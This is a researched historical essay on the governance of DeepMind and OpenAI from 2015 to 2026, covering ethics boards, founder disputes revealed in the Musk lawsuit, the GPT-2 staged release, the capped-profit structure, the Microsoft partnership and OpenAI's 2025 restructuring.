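Google tried a more public form of oversight on 26 March 2019, when it announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight outsiders. *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* (Piper, 2019) reported that the council would have met four times that year to discuss subjects such as biased algorithms and military uses of AI. The council could make recommendations but had no power over Google's products.

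Thousands of Google employees signed a letter against the appointment of Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, to Google's AI ethics council because of her views on transgender people, gay rights and immigration, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to employee criticism*. Neowin's *Google kills off its AI ethics council just a week after formation* added that the choice of Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company, troubled employees who had opposed Google's military work. Another member, Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. Google ended the council on 4 April and said in an update to *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019) that the group "can’t function as we wanted".

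The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who had agreed to serve on Google's advisory council, thought the public lost something when Google dissolved it. Bryson (2019) wrote in *What We Lost When We Lost Google ATEAC* that the members were going to spend the whole first meeting testing Google's draft policy on facial recognition for weaknesses. That would have been useful, but a day was at least a quarter of the time Google expected from them. A council that met so rarely could have improved a few policies but would have missed most of what Google did.

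Google had now given up two groups with publicly named members within six months. The membership of DeepMind's ethics board was still secret.

### How far the critics and the admirers disagreed

The critics rarely attacked the founders' motives. Powles and Hodson wrote that there was "no reason to disbelieve the sincerity" of DeepMind's assurances about Google. Huppert's panel believed DeepMind Health had begun with a desire to act ethically. Even Caldicott, who rejected the legal case for the transfer in her letter, acknowledged there that apps like Streams could benefit patients.

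Admirers also didn't usually defend what critics attacked. Ford assured his readers that the scientists were committed to helping humanity, which is compatible with everything the ICO found. Doctors who wanted to save lives asked for the app, engineers who wanted to help them built it quickly, and 1.6 million people heard nothing about it until a journalist found out. Good motives may even have made this more likely, since DeepMind itself said it had been in a hurry to help.

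The disagreement was about how much to rely on good motives. Someone who trusts a laboratory's leaders will see a voluntary panel or a public promise as a sign of character and expect them to honour it. Powles and Hodson wanted the promise in a contract, because DeepMind's leaders might leave or Google might overrule them. The events of November 2018 supported the critics on this point. Hassabis and Suleyman were still in charge and signed the announcement, but the 2016 assurance was reduced to what the contracts required.

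The two sides disagreed more about market power. Powles and Hodson feared that Google and DeepMind could quickly gain a monopoly over the analysis of health data. The review panel shared some of that worry but took comfort from DeepMind's use of open technical standards, which would let hospitals switch suppliers. People divided differently over the science. Hinton, who worked for Google, also doubted DeepMind's route to AGI, while some of the company's strongest critics on privacy called for better technology in hospitals.

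Readers of Tegmark's book at the end of August 2017 could have known about the ruling, which was eight weeks old. Readers of Ford's book in late November 2018 could have known that the review panel had asked whether Alphabet might override DeepMind, and that Google had since announced it was taking over the health team.

All these disputes were about DeepMind. OpenAI had no parent company to overrule it, and its critics, such as Bostrom, had mostly asked whether openness was safe. A careful reader before 2020 therefore had good reason to doubt that DeepMind's promises would bind Google, but much less evidence for judging OpenAI. The reader still could not have found out whether DeepMind's ethics board was working, or whether the company's founders still trusted the terms they had agreed with Google.

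## What was happening in private, 2015 to 2019

DeepMind's ethics board met once, in August 2015, and agreed on nothing, according to Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*. DeepMind's leaders then spent years trying to renegotiate their relationship with Alphabet, and at one point planned to leave it. OpenAI's founders spent much of 2017 arguing about how to turn their nonprofit into a company and who would run it. Tegmark and Ford both published their books during this period.

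Mallaby drew heavily on interviews. Most of the evidence about OpenAI consists of emails, texts and a private journal that came out through Musk's lawsuit against the company, which went to trial in 2026. Documents from the time are usually better evidence than memories, but OpenAI and Musk's lawyers each published the passages that helped their case, and the founders decided many things by phone.

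### The meeting at SpaceX

The board met at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, where Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman heard DeepMind's plans. Four months later Musk was co-chair of OpenAI and Hoffman was one of its donors. In Mallaby's account, Hassabis was angry because he had invited both men in good faith and thought they had used what they heard to double-cross him.

Emails from that summer support part of the complaint. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, an online compilation, opens in May 2015 with Altman asking Musk about a "Manhattan Project for AI". Altman doubted that anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, so he thought someone other than Google should do it first. On 24 June he proposed a laboratory whose technology would belong to a foundation. Five people, including himself, Musk and Bill Gates, would decide how to use the technology in unclear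 cases. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

So Musk had agreed to help start a rival before he went to DeepMind's safety meeting. That makes his attendance harder to defend, but it also means he did not get the idea there. The case against Hoffman is weaker because none of the compiled emails from before August mentions him.

A safety board has to hear about a laboratory's most advanced work, and the people who understand that work best often have money or ambitions in the same field. Hassabis would understandably not want to meet with the same people again. But he could have found other members, and in public he spoke as if he had. In *How Google Plans to Solve Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he described an internal board of philosophers, lawyers and businesspeople, and said DeepMind would probably disclose their names "shortly". Later that year Suleyman said the board was still operating.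 If Mallaby is right that the board met only once, neither remark gave the public a fair idea of how little it was doing.

Hassabis also said in 2016 that he was working to create an outside board shared by several computing companies. He may have meant the Partnership on AI, an industry body that started that year. Brockman told Musk in a January 2018 email that Hassabis had created the partnership "to steal OpenAI's thunder". OpenAI left this remark out when it published the email in 2024. The remark is a competitor's opinion, and is better evidence of how much the two laboratories distrusted each other than of why Hassabis wanted the partnership.

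### DeepMind tries to renegotiate

After the failed meeting, DeepMind's leaders looked for something stronger than an advisory group. Mallaby describes talks with Alphabet about a governing board with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. Alphabet, like DeepMind, would have needed the votes of at least two members from outside its own three to win a majority.

This would have been a major change for a subsidiary whose founders had no seats on its legal board. But someone would have had to choose the independent members, and Alphabet could still have dismissed directors unless it gave up some of its voting rights. Even a fully independent board couldn't have made Alphabet keep paying for research. If DeepMind had refused to hand over a system, Alphabet could have cut the lab's budget.

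Perhaps for that reason, the leaders also considered raising $5 billion and leaving. Hoffman offered $1 billion of it, although he was already a donor to OpenAI. DeepMind lost about $572 million in 2018, up by more than half from the year before. The $5 billion would have covered nearly nine years of losses at the 2018 rate, or a little over three years if losses had kept growing that fast.

The founders also could not take DeepMind with them, because Alphabet owned it. They could resign and hope their researchers would follow, but they would leave behind the company's code and its access to Google's computers. In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI believed DeepMind had rented 5,000 graphics processors from Google's other AI group for AlphaGo, more than eight times as many as OpenAI owned. This was a rival's estimate, but it fits what Hassabis told Ford about why he chose Google.

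In 2018 the two sides got as far as a term sheet, a summary of proposed terms that usually precedes a binding contract. It provided for $15 billion over a decade, an average of $1.5 billion a year, which was more than two and a half times DeepMind's 2018 loss. On paper this was a much better deal than leaving with $5 billion, because DeepMind would have had both the money and more independence.

DeepMind was still an Alphabet subsidiary at the end of 2019, and the talks ended in 2021 without a deal. Alphabet had reason to hesitate, since the founders wanted it to keep funding DeepMind while giving up some of its control over the results. Mallaby also describes considerable tension around 2017 between Hassabis and Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, who was more concerned with the near term. DeepMind's leaders had relied on the sympathy of Larry Page, who had led the purchase of the company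 but no longer ran Google from day to day. They now had to persuade executives who had made them no promises.

### OpenAI runs short of money

OpenAI's founders had a related problem. They controlled their organisation but could not pay for the research they wanted to do.

OpenAI's budget was far smaller than the billion dollars announced at its launch. In February 2016, two months after the launch, Altman told Musk that OpenAI would need more than he had planned because salaries were high and Musk wanted to grow quickly. According to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), they settled on $20 million a year from Musk for three years, $10 million a year from Altman and $5 million a year from others. The three-year total of $105 million is close to what tax filings show OpenAI received from 2016 to 2018.

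The lawsuit also narrows down how much Musk gave. PBS put it at about $38 million between December 2015 and May 2017. Musk's money manager counted $31.4 million for 2016 and part of 2017, about two-thirds of OpenAI's revenue in those two years. According to Brockman's notes, Musk complained in November 2017 that he hadn't expected to provide 70 percent of the cash, and that some people named on OpenAI's website had contributed nothing.

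OpenAI spent much of its early money on staff. On launch day, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone who had joined. The next day, OpenAI raised each founding researcher's salary from $175,000 to $275,000 and asked them to personally promise to ignore other offers. In February 2016, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and told Brockman to pay whatever it took.

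Then computing became the larger problem. In June 2017 Sutskever explained to Musk why a small laboratory could no longer keep up. Extra machines can run many experiments at once or one big experiment quickly, and he thought 95 percent of progress came from big, fast experiments. Until recently, nobody could easily combine hundreds of processors on a single experiment, so Google's huge stock of machines gave it only a modest advantage over a university. Now that researchers had solved that problem, the smallest cluster that could compete was 10 to 100 times larger.

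OpenAI saw this in its own work on Dota 2, a team video game. Each experiment on a simplified version, with one player on each side, already used more than 1,000 processor cores. The full game, with five on each side, would need experiments at least ten times larger. In July Sutskever asked for an increase from 600 graphics processors to 5,000, which would cost up to $12 million, plus $5 million to $6 million a year to run them. Donors could probably cover that, but he expected the bill to grow exponentially every year and thought building AGI might take nearly $10 billion of hardware.

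Musk already had doubts about the nonprofit in December 2016, when he wrote to colleagues at his company Neuralink that it "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move", because people at OpenAI worked with less urgency than those at DeepMind. By 13 July 2017 he had told Brockman that a nonprofit had been right at first but might not be any longer. Brockman and Sutskever agreed. A week later Brockman set out a path on which OpenAI would remain a nonprofit until the end of 2017, become a for-profit research and hardware company in 2018, and become a government project at an unknown date.

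When Tegmark's *Life 3.0* came out at the end of August, OpenAI was still legally a nonprofit, but its leaders had already agreed to change its structure.

### The struggle over control

On 11 August 2017 OpenAI's program beat top professional players at one-on-one Dota. Musk told the others that this was "the triggering event" for the next step, and they negotiated over a company for the next six weeks. *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman* reports that Shivon Zilis, who carried messages between Musk and the others, counted more than 20 versions of the plan.

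Brockman and Sutskever were willing to give Musk a majority of the shares and to accept his control for two or three years. One version of the ownership table they proposed gave Musk 51.2 percent, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever 11 percent each. But Zilis reported on 28 August that they insisted on an "ironclad agreement" that no single person would have absolute control of AGI. Musk found this "very annoying" and told her to encourage them to start their own company. That month he also approved withholding his usual quarterly donation of $5 million, and Hoffman later covered salaries and running costs.

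On 13 September Musk proposed a board on which he would appoint four directors and the other three founders would hold three seats. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 or 16 members. With four of 16 seats, he would have a quarter of the votes.

The rule for adding directors made this less reassuring. All but one of the existing directors would have to agree to each new one, so any two members of a seven-person board could block an appointment, and Musk would have chosen four of the seven. He may well have intended to let the board grow, but the other directors could not have enlarged it and diluted his control without support from his appointees.

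Two days later, Musk's money manager registered a new company, Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies. It was a public benefit corporation, the same legal form OpenAI's business has today. On 20 September, Sutskever sent Musk a long email on behalf of himself and Brockman, under the subject "Honest Thoughts". They told him that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he didn't want that, but he had also insisted on being chief executive while admitting that he hated the job. They pointed out that since he feared Hassabis might create an AGI dictatorship, it made no sense to create another possible dictator.

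Brockman and Sutskever also criticized Altman in the email. They couldn't understand why he cared so much about being chief executive, and asked whether AGI was really his main motivation. They blamed themselves for letting the prospect of financial returns in two or three years distract them from the question of control.

Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay. The next day Altman wrote that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!"

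OpenAI's later accounts blame Musk almost entirely for the breakdown. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) adds that he said he needed majority ownership to help accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars, and that he talked about his children controlling AGI. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports similar testimony from Altman, who recalled Musk saying he might pass control to his children, though he had not thought about it much. Both versions come from Musk's opponents, but the emails of September 2017 are enough to establish that he wanted control, regardless of what he said about his children.

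### Tesla and Musk's departure

In the weeks that followed, Musk tried to persuade the others to merge OpenAI into Tesla, his car company. According to OpenAI, Tesla would have provided a budget of $1 billion immediately and more each year after that. Brockman and Sutskever had already seen that the directors of a listed car company would have to consider its shareholders' interests, which could conflict with OpenAI's aim of benefiting humanity.

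OpenAI also considered raising $10 billion through an initial coin offering, a sale of digital tokens to the public. Its safety staff worried about the consequences. According to OpenAI, Musk supported the idea in mid-January 2018 but opposed it by the end of the month, predicting "a massive loss of credibility". He also wrote that OpenAI was on a path of certain failure relative to Google.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI whom Musk had hired for Tesla, gave the fullest argument for merging OpenAI with Tesla. He estimated that DeepMind had spent about $250 million in 2016, not counting computing, while Alphabet made roughly $20 billion in profit. He argued that OpenAI could not match those resources with donations, and that if it kept publishing, Google could copy its ideas and use them at a far larger scale. He thought a new product would take years and distract the researchers,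 but Tesla already had cars on the road. Self-driving software could raise Tesla's value, and the revenue could pay for AI research.

Karpathy was right about the cost, but the plan depended on Tesla having a fully self-driving car in about two to three years. It would also have made OpenAI part of a large technology company, as DeepMind was. Musk agreed with Karpathy and forwarded his email to Sutskever and Brockman on 1 February. They rejected the plan, and on 20 February Musk told OpenAI's staff that he was leaving.

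Around that time Zilis asked Musk by text whether she should stay "close and friendly" with OpenAI to keep information flowing. He said yes, and that he planned to recruit three or four of its people for Tesla. Musk had already hired Karpathy away from OpenAI the previous June, while Musk was still a director of the nonprofit. In December 2018 he put OpenAI's chance of being relevant compared with DeepMind and Google at "0%. Not 1%", unless it could raise billions a year immediately.

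Altman had a new funding plan within weeks of Musk's departure. On 25 March 2018 Zilis told Musk that four or five large companies were interested in investing, with returns capped at 50 times their investment. OpenAI sent Musk a draft of its Charter eight days later and published it the following week. OpenAI was therefore already planning to sell a stake to investors when it wrote in the Charter that it would need "substantial resources".

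On 31 August, Altman sent Musk a term sheet for the new company, with a warning that investors should think of their money "in the spirit of a donation", because they might lose it all and nobody could know what money would mean after AGI. Musk's money manager read it and called it a "pretty plain vanilla for-profit structure", which he thought would be hard to reconcile with the story of a noble cause.

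### What the public heard

While Ford was conducting his interviews in 2018, OpenAI was designing an investment vehicle. DeepMind's term sheet with Alphabet dates from the same year. Ford could not have known about the term sheet, but he might have learned something if he had asked OpenAI's leaders how they planned to fund their research.

| Public statement | What was happening in private | Assessment |
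|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2015: funders have committed $1 billion | Musk offered to cover any shortfall, but by February 2016 the plan was for $105 million over three years | Misleading |
| OpenAI, December 2015: researchers will be strongly encouraged to publish | Within a month Sutskever expected less openness later, and Musk agreed | True at first, but incomplete |
| Hassabis, 2016: the ethics board's names will probably come out "shortly" | The board had met once, without agreeing anything | Misleading about how active the board was |
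| OpenAI's Charter, April 2018: it will need "substantial resources" | Altman was already discussing capped returns with investors | True, but incomplete |
| Hassabis to Ford, 2018: Google agreed to an ethics board | There was no sign of a second meeting after three years | True, but it gave a false impression |
| Hassabis to Ford, 2018: Google agreed to autonomy over research and culture | DeepMind's leaders wanted much more independence than they had | True, but incomplete |

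The statements in the table are mostly accurate, but they leave things out. Hassabis could hardly have told Ford about confidential talks with his employer, and a company planning to raise money doesn't normally announce it before it has terms. Hassabis's remark about the ethics board is harder to excuse, because he brought the board up himself as an example of Google's foresight.

At OpenAI's launch, the founders promised to encourage staff to publish their research, including as papers, but that promise had also weakened by 2018. In a January email praising OpenAI's progress, Brockman told Musk, "We don't encourage paper writing". He was explaining why OpenAI had submitted fewer papers than Google to a major conference, and it still released code and blog posts. In its Charter three months later, OpenAI said it published most of its research, which may have been accurate.

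In March 2019 Altman sent Musk a draft announcement of the capped-profit company. The draft said that OpenAI had considered becoming a for-profit but feared that this would mean giving up its mission. The founders probably did fear this. But in 2017 they had agreed to create a for-profit, and the talks had failed over who would control it, a dispute the draft did not mention.

### Where the later histories differ

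The main books about the two laboratories came out while the evidence was still emerging. Cade Metz's *Genius Makers* (2021) appeared before OpenAI published any of the founders' emails, and Parmy Olson's *Supremacy* (2024) appeared the year the first of them became public. Keach Hagey and Karen Hao could use those emails in *The Optimist* and *Empire of AI* (both 2025), but not the journal passages that the court unsealed in January 2026. Mallaby's book came out in March 2026, before Musk, Altman and Brockman testified. None of these writers had all the documents available today, so some of their disagreements may come from timing more than judgement.

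Mallaby interviewed Hassabis at length, which probably explains why he portrays the SpaceX meeting as a betrayal of Hassabis. For *Ego, fear and money*, a newspaper history of the field that covers both laboratories, Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) drew on the New York Times's conversations with more than 80 executives, scientists and entrepreneurs. They described it as a story of "ambition, fear and money". Using many sources helps guard against relying on one person's version, but it usually reveals less about what that person was thinking.

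The histories also differ over when Musk and Page fell out. *The control key* dates their argument about machines replacing people to Musk's birthday party in 2013, before Google bought DeepMind. Metz and colleagues, who interviewed two people who were there, place it at his birthday party in July 2015. The two men may have argued more than once. An argument in 2013 would help explain why Musk tried to stop the sale of DeepMind. By July 2015, he had already agreed to help Altman start a competitor, so an argument at that party could not have been the original cause of OpenAI.

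The most important disagreement is about what went wrong. Mallaby reports that Hassabis hoped to gather the best scientists in one secluded team, similar to the Manhattan Project, so that nobody would have to rush. From that point of view, OpenAI's founding did serious damage because it started a race between laboratories. Musk thought Hassabis's plan would let one company decide everyone's future. He wrote of DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy", and in February 2018 Zilis told him there was little chance of a good future unless someone slowed Hassabis down.

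Both fears were reasonable, and they match the two sides of the earlier argument between Musk and Bostrom over openness. The ethics board was supposed to make the single laboratory trustworthy, but it had agreed on nothing. Mallaby leans toward thinking a race was inevitable anyway. That is hard to test, but the race did begin early. The emails show that Altman was already thinking about beating Google in May 2015.

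Musk and OpenAI disagree about whether his co-founders deceived him. Musk testified that he lost confidence that Altman would keep OpenAI a nonprofit, and by late 2022 feared that Altman was trying to "steal the charity". His own emails make it hard to argue that in 2017 he wanted OpenAI to stay purely a nonprofit. Bloomberg also judged, in *Musk’s Trial Against OpenAI Hits Some Rough Spots in First Week* (2026), that questioning had cast some doubt on his account.

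### Sincere, naive or tactical

Brockman's private journal is the best evidence for a cynical view of the founders. Fortune (2026) quotes an entry from September 2017 that asks, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He thought accepting Musk's terms would ruin both "our ability to choose" and "the economics". So he objected to Musk's control partly because of money, and OpenAI's later accounts of the dispute leave that out. He testified that becoming a billionaire was a secondary motivation, but "it definitely mattered" (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Juicy details from Greg Brockman’s deposition*, 2026).

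Brockman's entry of 6 November 2017 is more ambiguous. He wrote that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp", meaning a public benefit corporation, and that they could not tell Musk they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". Fortune reports that Brockman and Altman had just assured Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit. ChatGPT Is Eating the World reproduces part of the order sending the case to trial, in which the judge found that the notes could be read as showing intent to deceive Musk.

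OpenAI answers that Brockman was explaining why they should not accept Musk's terms, and that they never did. The fuller text partly supports this. Brockman planned to tell Musk that they had concerns and wanted to see how much money they could raise, which would have been honest. But he also admitted that Musk would be right to say they "weren't honest with him in the end" about still wanting a for-profit without him. He added that taking the nonprofit from Musk to convert it would be "pretty morally bankrupt". His writing this in a private journal suggests that he cared about more than money and had an uneasy conscience.

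The founders also used their ideals deliberately. Three days before OpenAI's launch, Musk wrote that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent. On a call in September 2017, he wanted to change the legal structure without losing the "moral high ground". Four months later, Brockman called it "our biggest tool" and listed ways to keep it, including trying to remain a nonprofit. The founders may have believed in these ideals, even though this language makes them look like advertising. An organisation that can't match Google's salaries will naturally emphasise whatever else it can offer, which may include things its leaders believe in.

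Private messages from 2015 strongly suggest that OpenAI's founders believed in their stated ideals, at least partly. Altman and Musk discussed safety and the danger of concentrated power long before they had an audience for it. In October 2015 Altman proposed a Safety Board that would act as a "second key" before OpenAI released anything dangerous. Two years later Brockman and Sutskever risked losing their largest donor over a question that would matter only if they succeeded in building AGI.

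Much of their behaviour also looks naive. Sutskever predicted in July 2017 that robotics would be "completely solved" within three years, and that OpenAI would completely solve the problem of adversarial examples (inputs designed to fool an AI system) by the end of August. People who expect progress that fast may not think hard about what their organisation will need in ten years. In September, he and Brockman admitted in writing that they had not seriously considered the implications of success. At DeepMind, the founders had sold their company and then tried to regain some of the control.

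Idealism and ambition are hard to separate in these disputes, because almost everyone's plan for preventing a dictatorship gave power to the person proposing it. It is more useful to ask whether the founders would accept limits on themselves. Musk would not give up the ability to block changes to his board. Altman told Musk in August 2018 that he did not expect to take any shares in OpenAI, which was a real sacrifice, but added that he might want some if the company built something valuable that was not AGI. DeepMind proposed a nine-member board with three seats for the founders' side, so the other six members could have outvoted them. This is probably the best evidence that Hassabis and his colleagues wanted more than freedom from Google.

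The evidence about OpenAI is more direct than the evidence about DeepMind, though. Historians can read what Brockman wrote to himself on the day of a difficult meeting, but they know Hassabis's side of the DeepMind talks largely from interviews he gave years later. If Alphabet's internal emails from 2015 to 2019 ever become public, DeepMind's leaders may look more calculating than they do now, or Alphabet's reasons for refusing them may look better.

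## OpenAI becomes a commercial company, 2019 to 2026

At the start of 2019 OpenAI was still a nonprofit with nothing to sell, although its leaders had been looking for investors for nearly a year. In February OpenAI held back a finished system, and within four weeks, in March, it announced a company whose investors could make a profit.

### The withheld model

GPT-2 was a program that OpenAI trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Given an opening sentence, it could continue for a page or more, often convincingly. OpenAI worried that people would use it to fake news stories, impersonate others online or automate spam. It published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but not the full model, the data or the training code. OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), quoted its Charter's warning that safety concerns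 would reduce its publishing. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

In May OpenAI turned the experiment into a "staged release". It published a larger version that month, a still larger one in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), in November. Between stages, OpenAI and outside partners looked for signs of misuse. OpenAI then reported the results of a Cornell survey in which people rated the credibility of GPT-2's writing. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and a model half its size 6.72, so publishing the full model seemed to add little danger. Another partner showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda for four ideologies, including jihadism and white supremacy, but OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

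OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 annoyed many AI researchers. According to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, two graduate students at Brown University with no background in language modeling had rebuilt the model by August, and OpenAI knew of five other groups that had too. Withholding GPT-2 kept it from determined people for about six months. OpenAI had expected some researchers to copy it, and mainly wanted to give everyone else time to discuss the risks. The lack of misuse could mean that withholding the model worked or that GPT-2 was never very dangerous.

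OpenAI's delayed release of GPT-2 is fairly good evidence that it meant what it said about safety. OpenAI had no product to protect, and it published the full model within nine months.

### How the profit cap worked

In March, OpenAI (2019) said that it would need to spend billions of dollars on computing and staff, and that no existing legal structure suited it. It therefore created a capped-profit company, which limited the first investors' returns to 100 times their investment.

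Suppose one of them put in $10 million in return for a hypothetical 1 percent of the company's profits. If the company eventually paid out $50 billion, the investor would keep its full share of $500 million, which is below the $1 billion limit. If the company paid out $300 billion, 1 percent would be $3 billion, but the investor would get only $1 billion and the other $2 billion would go to the nonprofit. The cap would make no difference until the company had paid out $100 billion.

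A cap that high would hardly matter at an ordinary start-up, but OpenAI argued that if it succeeded in building AGI, it would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it owed to investors and employees. It negotiated the cap separately with each investor and expected later investors to accept lower multiples.

OpenAI also allowed only a minority of the nonprofit's board to hold stakes in the company, and only directors without stakes could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission, for example on payouts. Every investor signed papers that began with a warning, in a purple box, that the company's duty to the Charter came before their returns.

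These were real safeguards, but the nonprofit's board could change them. In the same announcement, OpenAI reserved the right to update the structure "as the world changes". In *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, Irpan (2020) asked what would stop OpenAI from sliding further toward profit, and how anyone could know that the cap of 100 times would not later become 1,000.

### Microsoft's money and the AGI clause

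Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019 and became OpenAI's preferred partner for commercializing any technology short of AGI. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that this did not contradict OpenAI's founding philosophy, because OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation to license any given technology" and would refuse if a licence went against the mission. That was a reasonable answer in 2019, when OpenAI could still afford to refuse, but it became harder to rely on as OpenAI took more of Microsoft's money. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026), Microsoft's investments reached $13 billion, including a single $10 billion deal that also gave it access to OpenAI's intellectual property. By then Microsoft had also become OpenAI's exclusive cloud computing supplier, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership*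 (2026).

The most important protection in the partnership was that Microsoft's rights excluded AGI, so the nonprofit could in principle decide not to commercialize AGI at all. Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that AGI was "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern". The exclusion gave OpenAI a great deal of power over Microsoft, because declaring that it had built AGI would have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's most valuable technology.

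OpenAI gave up most of this power in two steps. Under an agreement of October 2025, a panel of independent experts must verify any declaration of AGI, and Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, including models built after AGI (OpenAI, 2025). The companies changed the terms again in April 2026. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* reports that Microsoft's licence became non-exclusive and that OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft 20 percent of revenue until 2030, up to an undisclosed total, regardless of technological progress.

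OpenAI gave up the AGI clause and in return can now sell its models through other cloud companies. The clause, like the reported power of DeepMind's ethics board, applied only to a future technology, and it had not protected anyone by the time OpenAI gave it up.

### From papers to products

GPT-3 followed in 2020, and OpenAI handled it very differently from GPT-2. Murray and Andhov (2026) point out in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* that customers had to pay to use it. OpenAI published a long paper about how it had built GPT-3 but did not release the model.

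Anyone who has a model's parameters can run, examine and change it on their own machines, but a customer of a paid service can only send text to OpenAI's computers and get text back. This lets OpenAI watch for misuse and cut off offenders, which it could not do with GPT-2 after publishing it. It also lets OpenAI charge for every use. From 2020 onward, OpenAI had reason to keep its models private both out of caution and for profit, and outsiders could no longer easily tell which motive explained a decision.

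ChatGPT, launched in November 2022, turned OpenAI's paid service into a mass-market business. When OpenAI released GPT-4 the following March, it ended its practice of describing its leading models in detail and did not disclose the model's size, training data or training method. Sutskever admitted that the main reason was competition.

In 2019 OpenAI wrote that it was focusing "exclusively on developing new AI technologies, not commercial products", and that it hoped to work out how to earn a return only after it had created safe AGI. It reversed that order within a few years. Murray and Andhov put its 2025 revenue at more than $20 billion. By the third quarter of 2026 its revenue was running at $50 billion a year, according to a Financial Times report cited in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026).

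OpenAI still shares some of its work, and in August 2025 it released two models with public parameters. But its founders had expected to decide for themselves when to be open, and by 2025 the company was negotiating this with an investor, Microsoft. Under the two companies' October 2025 agreement, OpenAI "is now able" to release models with public parameters if they meet certain capability criteria.

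### Five days in November 2023

In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying it had lost confidence in his candor. The 2019 structure was meant to give the board this power. The directors controlled the company and owed their duty to the mission, and neither Microsoft nor any other investor had a vote.

Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were gone. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) names Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley among those who lost their seats. Adam D'Angelo, on the board since at least March 2019, remains a director.

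The board kept its legal authority, but most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Microsoft already had rights to OpenAI's technology, so it could have rebuilt much of the laboratory in-house. The directors would then have controlled an organisation with few people, little money and large computing bills. Employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back, because the company formed in 2019 had given them stakes whose value depended on its success.

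Murray and Andhov conclude that commercial interests prevailed over the mechanism meant to keep OpenAI accountable. They are right about the result, but they make the motives sound simpler than they probably were. The board explained very little to the staff, many of whom may honestly have thought it was wrecking a laboratory that was doing good. The directors may also have been right about Altman but handled his dismissal badly.

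The episode weakens the case for relying on a board's legal powers. Staff loyalty had helped DeepMind's founders bargain with Google, but at OpenAI it enabled the chief executive to defeat the board that was supposed to supervise him.

### Who owns and who controls OpenAI since 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. A public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would hold some shares and do charitable work in health care, education and science. Delaware's attorney general had already begun a review in October. After she and California's attorney general objected, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control, and the restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025.

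| Holder | Stake in October 2025 | Power over the company |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation (the nonprofit) | 26%, about $130 billion | Appoints all directors and can remove them; must approve any change to the mission; can halt the release of a model |
| Microsoft | About 27%, about $135 billion | Can vote to remove directors; has rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032 |
| Employees, former employees and other investors | 47% | Can vote to remove directors |

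The Foundation's special voting rights come with its Class N shares. The company's agreement with the California Attorney General also requires the Foundation's written approval before the company can sell its main assets or give any other shareholder the right to vote for directors.

The other shareholders do have one way to put pressure on the board. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a former OpenAI employee and three other critics, reports that the new company's certificate lets shareholders remove a director with two-thirds of their votes, though they cannot remove more than a third of the board in a year. If the Foundation voted its 26 percent against a removal, about nine-tenths of the other votes would have to be in favor. Microsoft held more than a third of those other votes, so shareholders could not remove a director over the Foundation's opposition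 without Microsoft's support.

The company's directors balance the mission against shareholders' interests in most business decisions, as in any public benefit corporation, but they must consider only the mission on safety and security. A Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board can require changes to a model or stop its release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The Delaware Department of Justice also secured a condition that the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but not serve as a director.

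That is a stronger power than any outsider has been able to confirm for DeepMind's ethics board. Its main weakness is that most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. According to OpenAI, the Foundation has eight directors, and all except Kolter sat on both boards at the start, with one more due to leave the company's board within a year. Altman sits on both. If the Foundation needed to dismiss the company's directors for neglecting the mission, most of its directors would have to vote to remove themselves from the company's board.

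Robert Weissman, of the campaign group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. He overlooked the board's attempt to do so in November 2023, but the failure of that attempt supports his conclusion better than inaction would have.

#### What the nonprofit gained and lost

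OpenAI also abolished the profit cap, which Irpan had worried might rise from 100 times an investment to 1,000 times. The company was then worth about $500 billion, so anyone who had bought in when it was worth less than $5 billion would have multiplied their money by 100 on paper, ignoring the effect of later share issues. OpenAI may therefore have dropped the cap at about the time it would have started to limit the first investors' returns.

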